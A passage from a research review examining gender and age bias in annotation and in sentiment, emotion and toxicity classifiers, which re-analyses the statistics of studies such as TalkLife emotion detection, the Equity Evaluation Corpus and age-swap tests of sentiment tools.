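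The smaller number of women could explain this. Of the workers, 29% said they were women and 56% said they were men, so a typical comment probably had ratings from about three women and five or six men. The researchers equalised the sets by drawing ten ratings per comment from each gender, with repeats allowed. Ten draws from three women still contain only three opinions, so the women's averages are noisier, and any classifier will match noisy labels less well. Al Kuwatly and colleagues used six men and six women for every comment and found no significant effect of gender in similar Wikipedia data.

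In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied four tasks, chosen largely because the annotators' genders were available. They measured how differently men and women used each rating scale, then repeatedly shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes to see how often chance produced a difference as large. They kept each person's ratings together when shuffling, so the effect of a few unusual annotators is unlikely to be mistaken for a gender difference.

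| Task | Men | Women | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in news headlines | 3 | 3 | 0.28 or higher for every emotion |
| Similarity of word pairs | 196 | 157 | 0.053 |
| Sentiment of tweets and blog posts | 736 | 744 | 0.02 |
| Natural language inference | 282 | 211 | 0.76 |

Men and women differed significantly only in their sentiment ratings. Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes. Choosing "very" instead of "somewhat" does not change whether a text counts as positive or negative. The researchers decided which ratings to compare after looking at charts of the data, which makes the p-value of 0.02 weaker evidence of a difference.

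The headline data are too limited to show whether men and women read emotions differently. The three men gave more ratings near zero, meaning they saw no emotion, than the three women did. But there are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so even the most extreme division would come up by chance one time in ten.

Biester and colleagues also tested whether annotators agree more with others of their own gender, and found no significant difference in any task. Both men and women tended to agree best with the combined ratings of all the other annotators, probably because averaging over more people removes more noise.

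### Labelling sexist tweets

Women and men labelled tweets as sexist at similar rates in one study, even though annotators' gender seems more likely to affect labels for sexism than for other categories. The study used the EXIST datasets, which contain English and Spanish tweets collected for competitions in sexism detection. Six people labelled each tweet, one man and one woman from each of three age groups. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) reports the label counts for 7,958 tweets from the 2023 edition. Women gave the label "sexist" 45.9% of the time and men 45.2%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.24).

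Men's and women's totals can be equal even when they disagree about particular tweets, so some researchers measure polarization by gender for each comment. Krippendorff's alpha between men's and women's labels was 0.48, so they often disagreed. But the study doesn't report agreement among women or among men, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with gender.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,920 tweets from the 2024 edition with a regression that gave each tweet and each annotator a separate baseline. Women's odds of calling a tweet sexist were 1.06 times men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the baselines, a smaller difference (1.02 times) appeared highly significant, for the same reason as in the first analysis of POPQUORN.

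Other traits did matter in this model. For example, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.63 times as high for annotators who had only finished high school as for those with a bachelor's degree. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that demographics account for about 8% of the variation in labels, but they seem to have misread their own results. If we use the standard residual variance for this type of regression (π²/3), differences between tweets account for 79% of the variation, annotators' personal baselines for 13% and language for 1%. The remaining 8% is the residual, so it does not measure the effect of demographics.

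The definition of sexism in EXIST may also keep the gender difference small. A tweet counts as sexist if it is sexist itself or if it describes or criticises sexism. Annotators therefore often only have to recognise that a tweet is about sexism, and men and women have less reason to disagree about that than about whether a joke is offensive.

In *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection*, Tahaei and Bergler (2024) added annotators' ages and genders to a classifier's input, and its F1 score rose from 0.78 to 0.81. The classifier had to predict each tweet's majority label, and every tweet had the same combination of ages and genders among its annotators, so age and gender carried no information about the answer. The improvement more likely came from other changes, since the second version also cleaned up the text and trained on six copies of each tweet.

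Annotators' attitudes seem to influence how they label sexism and misogyny. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) had new annotators label two existing datasets and fill in psychological questionnaires. Those with neosexist attitudes (roughly, resentment of efforts towards gender equality) labelled fewer texts as sexist, while those with right-wing authoritarian attitudes labelled more. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) also found that sexist attitudes, political leaning and personality affected how 109 people labelled misogynistic tweets. A team that recruits equal numbers of men and women may therefore still have annotators whose views on sexism are unbalanced.

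In the first study by Sap and colleagues, women found racist posts more offensive than men did. This is the clearest gender difference in labelling, but the second study did not detect it.

### Men's posts on TalkLife

The writer's gender makes a more consistent difference. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers on 1.7 million English posts by 146,883 users of TalkLife, a platform for sharing emotional experiences. Users tag their posts with a mood and state their own gender, so the researchers did not need to guess gender, and the test labels could not contain annotators' misjudgements of men's feelings.

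They registered their plan before the analysis, with two competing predictions. Classifiers might make more errors about women, who are often under-represented in training data, or about men, who on average express emotions less and report more difficulty describing their feelings.

Smirnov and colleagues selected 16 of the platform's 64 mood tags, such as lonely, furious and excited, and grouped the tags into five emotions and into positive and negative moods. They converted every classifier's output to positive, negative or neutral, so mistaking anger for sadness did not count as an error.

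The study measures two kinds of error, valence and salience. Suppose a classifier labels 90 sad posts, 30 as positive, 30 as neutral and 30 as negative. The valence error is the share of posts with the wrong sign among those labelled positive or negative, here 30 out of 60, or 50%. The salience error is the share of neutral labels among the neutral and correct ones, also 30 out of 60. The total error is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

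The registered analysis covered nine classifiers. Six had learned from examples, and three used dictionaries that list words with their emotional associations. The table shows how often the valence error was significantly higher for one gender.

| Level of analysis | Comparisons | Higher for men | Higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative moods | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
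| 16 mood tags | 144 | 115 | 0 |

Smirnov and colleagues also tested nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. All nine had higher valence and salience errors for men. This analysis was exploratory because it was not in the registered plan.

The 207 comparisons in the table all use the same posts, so they are not independent. The significance test also treats each post as independent, although users wrote about 12 posts each on average. This makes the p-values too small, and some of the 115 differences for single tags might not be significant under a stricter test. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since the data cover almost 147,000 users and no significant result went in the other direction.

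Men may choose their mood tags less carefully, and this objection is harder to rule out. If more men leave the tag on "happy" while complaining about their day, every classifier will appear less accurate on men's posts.

The study is also limited to English, to two genders and to posts from August 2011 to January 2019. People who join a platform to talk about their feelings may write differently from other people. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran every model on their own computers and tested no commercial ones, so the gap may be smaller or larger in the most capable language models.

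### Human readers and men's texts

Human readers also make more mistakes about men's texts. Smirnov and colleagues examined enISEAR, a dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of events that made the writer feel a particular emotion. For example, one writer felt disgust after reading that hunters had killed a famous lion. The dataset's creators removed the emotion word from each description and asked five annotators to choose the emotion from a list of seven.

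| Labels compared with the writer's emotion | Errors, men's texts | Errors, women's texts | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,005 individual labels | 27.8% | 23.6% | 0.001 |
| Majority label for each text | 23.4% | 18.2% | 0.047 |

The second row is safer to rely on. Annotators who read the same vague sentence tend to make the same mistake, so the five labels are not independent. The result for majority labels is only just significant.

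Majority voting reduced the errors for both genders, but the gap did not shrink. It was 4.2 points for individual labels and 5.2 points for majority labels. If random errors had caused the gap, voting should have removed much of it. Annotators seem to make the same mistakes about men's texts, so more annotators of the same kind would probably not help much.

Careless mood tags are a less likely explanation here, because the writers described an event for an emotion that the researchers had specified.

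### The bias attribution factor

Researchers often use classifiers to compare how common an emotion is in two groups. Suppose a share *f* of the posts in each group is sad, and one group consists of women and the other of men. A classifier misses a share *e* of the women's sad posts and a share *e* + *d* of the men's. It therefore detects sadness in *f*(1 − *e*) of the women's posts and *f*(1 − *e* − *d*) of the men's. The relative difference is

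*f*(1 − *e*) / [*f*(1 − *e* − *d*)] − 1 = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − *d*) − 1.

Smirnov and colleagues call this the bias attribution factor. Because *f* cancels out, the factor does not depend on how common sadness is. If the classifier misses 30% of women's sad posts and 35% of men's, then *e* = 0.30, *d* = 0.05 and the factor is 0.70/0.65 − 1, or 7.7%. If 20% of posts in both groups are sad, the classifier detects sadness in 14% of women's posts and 13% of men's.

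On TalkLife, the factor exceeded 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and reached 50%. Averaged over models, it was highest for excited (24%), furious (17%) and lonely (16%), and lowest for annoyed (4%).

The bias is a bigger problem for comparisons between men and women than for studies of public mood over time. Smirnov and colleagues warn that a change in who is posting could look like a change in mood. But the factor compares an all-female group with an all-male one, and a smaller shift has a smaller effect. If the share of women rises from 40% to 60%, the classifier in the example detects 68% of sad posts instead of 67%, and sadness appears to increase by 1.5%. Even with a factor of 50%, the same shift would produce an apparent increase of only about 8%. For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after the election of Spain's prime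 minister and a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after Kobe Bryant died.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, which here are positive posts labelled negative. Suppose 40% of both men's and women's posts are negative and the rest are positive. A classifier mislabels 30% of women's posts and 35% of men's, with the same error rates for negative and positive posts. Out of 100 posts by women, it labels 46 negative, 28 correctly and 18 by mistake. Out of 100 posts by men, it labels 47 negative, 26 correctly and 21 by mistake. The classifier misses more of the men's negative posts but still labels slightly more of the men's posts negative overall.

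This could happen in practice, since error rates on TalkLife were higher for men's posts, both positive and negative. Correcting a count for gender bias therefore requires each gender's error rates on both kinds of post.

### Men's hotel reviews

Thelwall found the same pattern in TripAdvisor reviews. A program trained on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels, half of them written by men, predicted ratings that correlated at about 0.78 with women's actual ratings and 0.76 with men's. Results were similar for four-star hotels, all hotels together and restaurants, and for smaller and larger training sets.

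Women's reviews were generally easier to classify, even for programs trained only on men's reviews. The one exception was with the largest training set, where a program trained on men's reviews did slightly worse on women's reviews than a program trained on both did on men's reviews.

The reviewers supplied the ratings themselves, so annotators cannot have caused this gap. The training data were balanced, so a shortage of men's reviews cannot explain it either. Training a separate program for each gender often improved accuracy a little, but doubling the data by including both genders always helped more.

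The gap is small, and Thelwall warns that it may not appear in other kinds of sentiment analysis. Men's ratings may also match their writing less closely than women's do, much as men might choose mood tags less carefully.

### Biased labels or less explicit writing

The higher error rates for men have two main explanations. Annotators may overlook men's emotions, so that classifiers learn to overlook them too. Alternatively, men may express their feelings less explicitly on average, which leaves less for people or classifiers to detect.

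Thelwall's result favours the second explanation, since no annotators were involved. The dictionary results in the TalkLife study favour it too. The dictionaries also made more errors about men, and they cannot have learned this from annotators who misread men's posts, because they were not trained on labelled posts. LEIA, one of the trained classifiers, learned from posts tagged by their own writers on another platform, and it showed the same gap between positive and negative moods.

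The enISEAR result is compatible with both explanations. Annotators made more mistakes about men's texts, and a classifier trained on their labels could learn these mistakes. But the annotators may have made those mistakes because men's texts contained fewer clues.

Studies of language use support the second explanation to some extent. Thelwall cites an analysis of posts by 75,000 Facebook users, in which women used more words for positive emotion, anxiety and sadness, and men expressed more anger. If men express anger more openly than other feelings, the gap should be smallest for angry posts. On TalkLife, the bias attribution factor was lowest for annoyed, frustrated and angry, as expected, but second highest for furious, which doesn't fit this explanation.

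Less explicit writing therefore probably accounts for much of the gender gap, but biased labels could add to it. To measure how much they add, researchers could train one classifier on writers' own labels and another on annotators' labels for the same posts. Any increase in the gap with annotators' labels would be due to those labels. Better annotation could reduce only that part of the gap, because annotators cannot recover feelings that writers left out.

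### From "my son" to "my daughter"

Classifiers can also treat a text differently depending on whether it mentions men or women. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 simple sentences for swap tests, with pairs such as "My son feels devastated" and "My daughter feels devastated". The researchers made the sentences by filling 11 templates with names, words for family members and emotion words.

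Researchers tested 219 systems that 50 teams entered in a competition. The systems gave each text a score from 0 to 1 for either the intensity of an emotion or how positive the text was. For each system, the researchers compared the scores for 1,584 pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender of the person mentioned.

| Score | Systems with higher scores for women | Systems with higher scores for men | No significant difference |
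|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Positive sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 |

Depending on the task, around 75% to 86% of the systems consistently gave one gender higher scores. The differences were small, averaging 0.03 or less for these systems, though the largest for a single pair was 0.34. With 1,584 pairs per system, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

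A system can pass this test even if its scores change a lot with gender, as long as the changes go in both directions and cancel out. For anger, the scores of the systems in the last column changed by about 0.04 on average when the gender changed, compared with less than 0.02 for the systems with a significant difference. Some of these larger changes favoured women and others favoured men. Most of the systems in the last column also performed poorly on real tweets.

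A simple system trained only on the competition's labelled tweets also showed a small gender bias. Some words for men or women must therefore have been associated with particular emotions in those tweets. Many of the other systems also used emotion dictionaries or models trained on other texts, so their bias could have had several sources.

### Swap tests of language models

Language models can change their answers after almost any edit to a prompt, which makes tests that swap gender harder to interpret. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased and the gender stayed the same. The difference is not significant, so the swap is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

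Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. The comparison doesn't make every bias disappear, because they still found a gender bias with this method in another task, where a model predicted people's occupations from short biographies.

*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) ran the Equity Evaluation Corpus on four small language models. For sentences with the word "displeasing", the smallest model gave an average anger score of 67 out of 100 when the person was male and 43 when the person was female. The 8-billion-parameter model's average scores were 28 and 31. But the models chose their answers partly at random, so the same sentence could receive a different score each time, and the three-point gap may be due to chance.

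In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and changed "man" to "woman" or the reverse. They asked six language models which of 26 emotions the person was feeling, and compared how often the models chose each emotion for men and for women. GPT-5-mini, TinyLLaMA and DeepSeek showed no significant differences. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral each differed on one emotion, and LLaMA on two.

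In total, four of the 155 tests gave significant results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, we would expect about eight by chance, so these results are not evidence of gender bias. Herbert and colleagues then tested ways of reducing bias in Mistral, although it had shown little by this measure.

However, the test can miss some kinds of bias because it only compares totals. If a model labels a man at a football match and a woman in a kitchen as angry, but not when their genders are swapped, the totals for men and women are equal. Herbert and colleagues cite earlier work by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues that did find gender stereotypes when language models were given a situation and a gender and had to name the emotion. Those models answered in the first person, which may encourage stereotypes more than judging someone else's emotion does.

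*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports a more consistent effect in a related task. Models from six families, including GPT, Grok and DeepSeek, classified sentences as morally fair or unfair. They classified sentences about non-binary people as fair more often, and sentences that addressed the reader as "you" less often. The study's explanation, that the training texts associate non-binary people with social justice and "you" with confrontation, is a guess.

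Most of the other research on gender has no findings on non-binary people. Smirnov and colleagues had too few posts by non-binary people to analyse, Biester and colleagues compared only male and female annotators, and the Equity Evaluation Corpus contains only male and female names and nouns.

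## Age differences in labelling and in classifier errors

Some widely used sentiment tools score a sentence as more positive when it describes young people than when it describes old people. Most of the evidence for this comes from one study of dated tools. Evidence about the age of annotators and writers is more limited than evidence about their gender. Many studies put everyone over 30 or 45 into a single group, and some of the most relevant studies examine tasks other than detecting emotion, sentiment or toxicity.

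### Swapping "old" for "young"

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested 15 sentiment tools on sentences from a community of older bloggers who often write about ageing. They sampled sentences containing the word "old" and kept 121 in which it referred to people or ageing, such as "Old age is worth waiting for." They then made a second version of each sentence by changing "old", "older" and "oldest" to "young", "younger" and "youngest". Running both versions through every tool produced 3,630 outputs, each positive, neutral or negative.

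The main result is that the tools chose positive over neutral more often for "young" sentences than for "old" ones, with a ratio of 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.11). The same ratio for negative over neutral was 0.88 (0.68 to 1.15), which is not a significant difference.

Díaz and colleagues describe the first result as "young" sentences being 66% more likely to be scored positively. But 1.66 is a ratio relative to neutral results, so the share of positive results rises by less than 66%. For one type of tool, the regression's estimates imply these shares:

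| Sentences | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "old" | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| With "young" | 44% | 35% | 21% |

The share of positive results increases by about two fifths. The share of negative results falls, though the ratio of negative to neutral results changes little.

The estimate of 1.66 applies only to lexicon-based tools that their developers validated on texts other than social media, such as film reviews and news. Nine of the 15 tools are lexicon-based and look up words in a list of positive and negative terms. The other six learned at least partly from example texts, and Díaz and colleagues call them corpus-based. The regression allows the effect of "young" to differ between these types, so 1.66 has to be multiplied by 0.59 if a tool is corpus-based, by 0.84 if its developers validated it on social media, and by both if both apply.

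| Type of tool | Validated on other texts | Validated on social media |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon-based | 1.66 | 1.39 |
| Corpus-based | 0.98 | 0.82 |

On these estimates, the corpus-based tools as a group did not favour "young". This fits poorly with one of Díaz and colleagues' explanations, that these tools learned age bias from the mostly young users of social media.

Only four of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to score "young" sentences as positive, and three of those were lexicon-based. A lexicon-based tool can only be affected by the swap if its word list includes "old" or "young", which may be why many of the tools showed no difference. If the list gives "young" a better score, the tool will repeatedly score "young" sentences higher, so 121 sentences provide little more evidence about it than a few would. The regression has no separate baseline for each tool or sentence,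 so the interval probably understates the true uncertainty.

Some of the swaps also produce odd sentences, such as "Young age is worth waiting for," but Díaz and colleagues found similar results with 558 sentences they wrote themselves.

### From "stubborn" to "obstinate" or "courageous"

A text can also suggest age without mentioning it. To study this, Díaz and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Adding and subtracting these lists can transfer a relationship from one word to another. In one set of embeddings,

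"stubborn" − "young" + "old" ≈ "obstinate"

"stubborn" − "old" + "young" ≈ "courageous".

The researchers made "older" and "younger" versions of 500 common adjectives in this way, using ten sets of embeddings. They put the adjectives into three sentences, such as "The … person wrote an amazing novel", and compared each version with a control adjective, the word closest in meaning to the original. Running the sentences through 15 tools produced about two million outputs.

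"Older" adjectives were 0.91 times as likely as the control adjectives to get a positive score, and "younger" ones were 1.09 times as likely. These effects are much smaller than the effect of the words "old" and "young" themselves.

This part of the study shows a bias in the embeddings more than in the sentiment tools. A sentiment tool should score "courageous" above "obstinate". The stereotype is in the embedding arithmetic that links youth with courage and age with obstinacy, and it can affect classifiers built on such embeddings.

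### Retraining without "old" and "young"

In the last part of the study, Díaz and colleagues trained their own classifiers on the data behind one of the tools, Sentiment140. The data are more than a million tweets that a program had labelled positive or negative according to their emoticons. They trained one classifier on all the tweets, another on only the 13,781 that contained "old" or "young", and a third on the rest. They then tested all three on 169 new pairs of sentences from the same blogs.

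| Training tweets | Average probability of positive, "young" | Average probability of positive, "old" | Additional sentences classified as positive with "young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 23 |
| Only those with "old" or "young" | 0.516 | 0.449 | 41 |
| Only those without | 0.567 | 0.561 | 2 |

Removing about 1% of the tweets cut the difference in probability from 0.067 to 0.006, roughly a factor of ten.

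This result is less impressive than it sounds because the classifiers treat a text as a collection of separate words. A classifier that has never seen "old" or "young" cannot link either word with a sentiment, so it will almost automatically pass a test that swaps them. It may still misjudge texts about retirement or grey hair. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with subtler forms of bias, and they do not report whether the classifier became more or less accurate.

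No annotator labelled the tweets in this experiment, so annotator bias cannot explain why the classifier scored "young" more positively than "old". The people who wrote the tweets must have used "old" more often alongside sad emoticons, perhaps when complaining about an old phone or about feeling old. Restricting the age-related tweets to those about people gave similar results, so complaints about things like old phones are not the whole explanation.

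### Are tools for social media more biased?

Díaz and colleagues' first experiment does not support their claim that tools validated on social media have a stronger age bias. They list this claim as a main finding and repeat it in a shorter version of the paper, *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2019). In the experiment, the factor for social media was 0.84, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.18, so the difference is not significant, and a value below 1 would mean less bias. These tools gave fewer positive scores to both "old" and "young" sentences.

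Díaz and colleagues' classification of the tools is also debatable. They list VADER among those validated on text from outside social media, although its creators presented it as a model for social media.

The embedding results come closest to supporting the claim. Adjectives from Twitter embeddings produced the most bias and those from Wikipedia embeddings the least. But the embeddings differed in size (25 to 200 numbers per word for Twitter, 50 to 300 for Wikipedia), and the researchers say they could not separate the effects of source and size. The result also concerns the texts used to train the embeddings, not those used to validate the sentiment tools. The retraining experiment used only tweets, so it offers no comparison with other texts.

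### Newer sentiment models

In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) tested 14 more recent sentiment and emotion models, many based on BERT or similar language models. They had a language model write sentences about teenagers, middle-aged people and elderly people, then rewrite each one for the other age groups. A model failed a test case if its scores for any two versions differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

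On average, the models failed 11% of the age tests. The rates ranged from 2.3% for a model built for tweets to 23.2%. Three small language models failed between 4.4% and 10.2%.

In the paper's summary, the failure rate is 5.8% for gender and about twice that for age. However, the gender results for the 14 individual models average 11.2%, so the 5.8% figure is probably wrong and the two rates are probably about equal. The age tests also give a model more chances to fail, because they compare three versions of a sentence and the gender tests compare only two.

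The failure rates do not show which age group the models favoured. A model that always scored elderly people lower would get the same result as one whose scores rose and fell unpredictably. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing gender swaps with paraphrases that leave gender unchanged. Kardkovács and colleagues did not make the equivalent comparison for age, so some failures may reflect general instability.

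Some swaps also change the sentence's meaning. One test sentence describes an elderly couple drinking tea on their porch and listening to classic music, "a scene reminiscent of a bygone era". With a teenage couple, the scene becomes surprising or funny, so a different score might be reasonable. Kardkovács and colleagues discarded 2,248 faulty test cases across all types of bias, but kept this one.

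Models that process images as well as text also associate old age with unpleasant feelings. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 17 models labelled the emotions that images evoke while playing either a young or an older person. In 746 cases, a model chose an unpleasant emotion only when playing the older person, compared with 239 only when playing the young one. Sadness and fear increased most. Telling the models to play a retired person without giving an age had much the same effect.

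### Older and younger annotators

Annotators' age may affect their labels. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and Al Kuwatly and colleagues found that training on older annotators' labels helped classifiers most when the test labels also came from older annotators. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that annotators under 30 labelled 15.8% of Wikipedia comments as personal attacks, compared with 18.5% for those over 30. This difference is harder to interpret because these are overall rates, and the two groups did not necessarily read the same comments.

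Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, looked for age differences in how people judge hate speech. They showed 170 people one hateful and one harmless post and asked them to rate 39 statements about each, such as "This post encourages violence." They then selected 13 of the statements to measure five underlying judgements, including how violent a post is and whether its accusations are groundless. In their model,

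answer = intercept + loading × underlying judgement + error.

The loading is how strongly an answer depends on the underlying judgement. The intercept is the answer people would give if that judgement were at zero, and the error is the part of the answer that the judgement does not explain.

Sang and Stanton tested whether loadings, intercepts and error sizes were the same for people up to 33 and people over 33. They found no significant difference in the loadings (p = 0.36) or the intercepts (p = 0.82). Only the size of the errors differed (p = 0.00003), mainly for the statements about violence and groundless accusations. This means that one group's answers to individual statements were more scattered around the underlying judgement, but Sang and Stanton do not report which group's.

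Sang and Stanton conclude that older people express different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations, although they acknowledge that the answer patterns do not directly show how beliefs differ. A difference in scatter is weak evidence for their conclusion, because it could also arise if one group read the statements less carefully or interpreted them in more varied ways. The older group had only 27 members, compared with 143 participants aged 18 to 33, and two posts are too few to represent hate speech in general.

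The sexism data analysed by Mohammadi and colleagues include many more older annotators. In a simple regression, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.91 times as high for people aged 46 or over as for 18- to 22-year-olds, and 1.23 times as high for people aged 23 to 45. Both differences appeared highly significant. When the model included a separate baseline for each annotator and each tweet, the ratio for the oldest group changed direction, to 1.12, the ratio for the middle group fell to 1.03, and neither was significant.

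The labels that Díaz and colleagues collected from 1,481 annotators are the obvious data for studying age differences in sentiment labelling, but Prabhakaran and colleagues give no breakdown of these annotators by age. *EASE* (2023) reports that a model predicted individual labels in these data much better when given the annotator's age. But some of the paper's numbers are puzzling. It gives 26.8% as the accuracy of random guessing among five labels, which should be 20%, and mentions more than 7,000 annotators. An exact age might also help a model recognise individual annotators, as rare combinations of traits did in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues.

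### What an age band hides

In these studies, the older group starts anywhere between 30 and 46. A band such as "46+" puts 46-year-olds in the same group as people in their eighties.

Suppose a band of 100 annotators aged 46 or over includes ten who are at least 65. Of those ten, 60% find a comment about an "old lady" toxic, compared with 30% of the other 90 and 30% of everyone under 46. The rate for the whole band is

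0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%.

A study that uses the "46+" band would have to detect a gap of three points, although the gap between the oldest annotators and everyone else is 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, it would need about 3,800 people in each group, compared with 40 for a 30-point gap. A non-significant result for "46+" is therefore not evidence that people in their seventies label like everyone else.

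The same problem affects datasets that balance their annotators by age. Each tweet in the sexism data has two annotators aged 46 or over, but both could be 50.

An average age gives even less information about who labelled a dataset. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments labelled for sentiment and emotion, reports an average age of 37.6 for its 170 annotators, which doesn't show whether any of them were over 60. Some annotators also did far more work than others, with a mean of 114 labels each but a median of 27.5, so the typical label may come from someone younger or older than the typical annotator.

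*ASAD* (2020), a dataset of Arabic tweets labelled for sentiment, has 69 annotators with an average age of 26. Only three of them, about 4%, are over 40. If all annotators did the same amount of work and each tweet had three annotators, about 12% of tweets would have at least one annotator over 40, and only one tweet in 200 would have a majority over 40. The gold labels therefore provide almost no information about how older Arabic speakers read these tweets.

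### Younger writers and old newspapers

The clearest result about writers' age comes from part-of-speech tagging, a more basic task in which a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Many language tools used to do this first. Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*, suspected that taggers would work better on older people's writing because the taggers were trained on old newspapers. The English data came from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1989 and the German data from the *Frankfurter Rundschau* of the early 1990s.

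Hovy and Søgaard tested two taggers on reviews from Trustpilot, where some users state their age, gender and location. In countries where the site has many reviewers, they are representative of the population in these respects, which is rare for online texts. Hovy and Søgaard annotated 600 sentences in each language and balanced the samples by gender and region, so that the effects of these would not be mistaken for an effect of age.

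| Language and tagger | Accuracy, writers under 35 | Accuracy, writers over 45 |
|---|---|---|
| German, TreeTagger | 87.4% | 89.4% |
| German, CRF++ | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| English, TreeTagger | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| English, CRF++ | 88.2% | 88.4% |

Both taggers were less accurate for younger writers in both languages. Hovy and Søgaard report that three of the four differences, and so at least one of the English ones, are significant. The German gap is more convincing, but a significant English gap is hard to reconcile with the sample size. By the usual formula, even the larger English gap of 0.34 points would need about 70,000 words per age group to be significant. 600 sentences cannot contain that many, because the researchers excluded sentences with more than 100 words and punctuation marks combined.

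Grammar partly explains the gap. Younger English writers used more verbs and particles, while older ones used more noun phrases, as newspapers do. In German, informal sentences that drop the pronoun, such as "Kann mich nicht beschweren" ("Can't complain"), led to tagging errors because they start with a verb. New slang does not explain the gap, since younger reviewers used no more words that were missing from the training data than older ones did.

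Domain skew was a bigger problem than age. On a measure of how often different word types follow each other, each age group's English reviews were at least 12 times as far from the newspaper text as from the other group's reviews.

### Older writers

*Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, suggests that sentiment models may misread older people's restrained style, for example by rating "The movie was good" as less positive than a younger person's gushing review. It cites Hovy and Søgaard, but they studied tagging, not sentiment, and found more errors for younger writers. The claim could still be true, because conventional grammar makes text easier to tag but doesn't supply the strong emotional words that help a sentiment classifier.

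Classifiers that recognise emotions from faces have more trouble with older people. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a review, describes a test of four commercial systems on photographs of young, middle-aged and older adults. The systems consistently did best on the youngest group and worst on the oldest. This is weak evidence about text classifiers, because wrinkles can resemble or mask an expression and have no obvious equivalent in writing.

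Trustpilot reviews would allow a good test for sentiment because they come with the writer's own star rating. Researchers could compare a classifier's errors for reviewers in their twenties, forties and seventies without relying on annotators. Smirnov and colleagues compared men and women in a similar way, using the writers' own mood tags. A test for emotions would need such tags from older writers, who may be rare on a platform like TalkLife.

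### Teenagers

Teenagers differ from the "under 35" group in the tagging study because adults usually label their posts. Röttger and colleagues, for example, recruited only people aged 18 or over for their hate-speech experiment and recorded no further details about age. If a 15-year-old writes "you ate that" under a dance video, the comment is praise, but an adult who doesn't know the expression might label it neutral. Slang also changes quickly, so a dataset like GoEmotions soon lacks current expressions.

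In a fair test of moderation, teenagers would label posts by people their own age, and researchers would then count both the harmless posts a classifier flags and the bullying it misses. If researchers counted only false alarms, a classifier that ignores unfamiliar slang would score well.

Research on chatbots has found another gap, which concerns what children reveal about themselves. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 safety classifiers, policies and benchmarks. Of the 144 definitions they could classify, 104 describe what a model produces, 25 what a user intends, and 15 the user's situation or the effects on the user. None covers a child reporting that another person is hurting them.

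The 104 include the six attributes of Perspective API, an odd choice because Perspective mainly scores comments by people. But the point applies to toxicity classifiers too. A child's message about being hit at home may contain no insult or threat, so a low toxicity score would be correct but useless for noticing that the child needs help.

Egal and Taskin also sent five invented messages from children to six chatbots. All six recognised the harm when a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but none did when a child mentioned an injury in passing while asking for homework help. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that specialists recommend.

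The test is small, and the two researchers wrote the messages themselves. They did not send matching messages from adults, so the results do not show that chatbots respond worse to children than to adults. They scored the replies independently and initially disagreed on six, all about the abused friend, so the chatbots' best result is also the one that depends most on the researchers' judgement.

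## Methods that model disagreement, and language models as annotators

A majority vote can hide a minority's view even when the annotators represent the population well. To preserve that view, researchers can recruit different annotators, train classifiers on the disagreement, or ask a language model to answer as a member of a particular group. These methods mostly address the first three premises: that texts can have several defensible labels, that labels depend on the annotator, and that datasets neither record who the annotators were nor balance the groups they came from. They change the labels but not the texts, whereas Díaz and colleagues retrained without the words "old" and "young".

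### Recruiting annotators from the groups a text mentions

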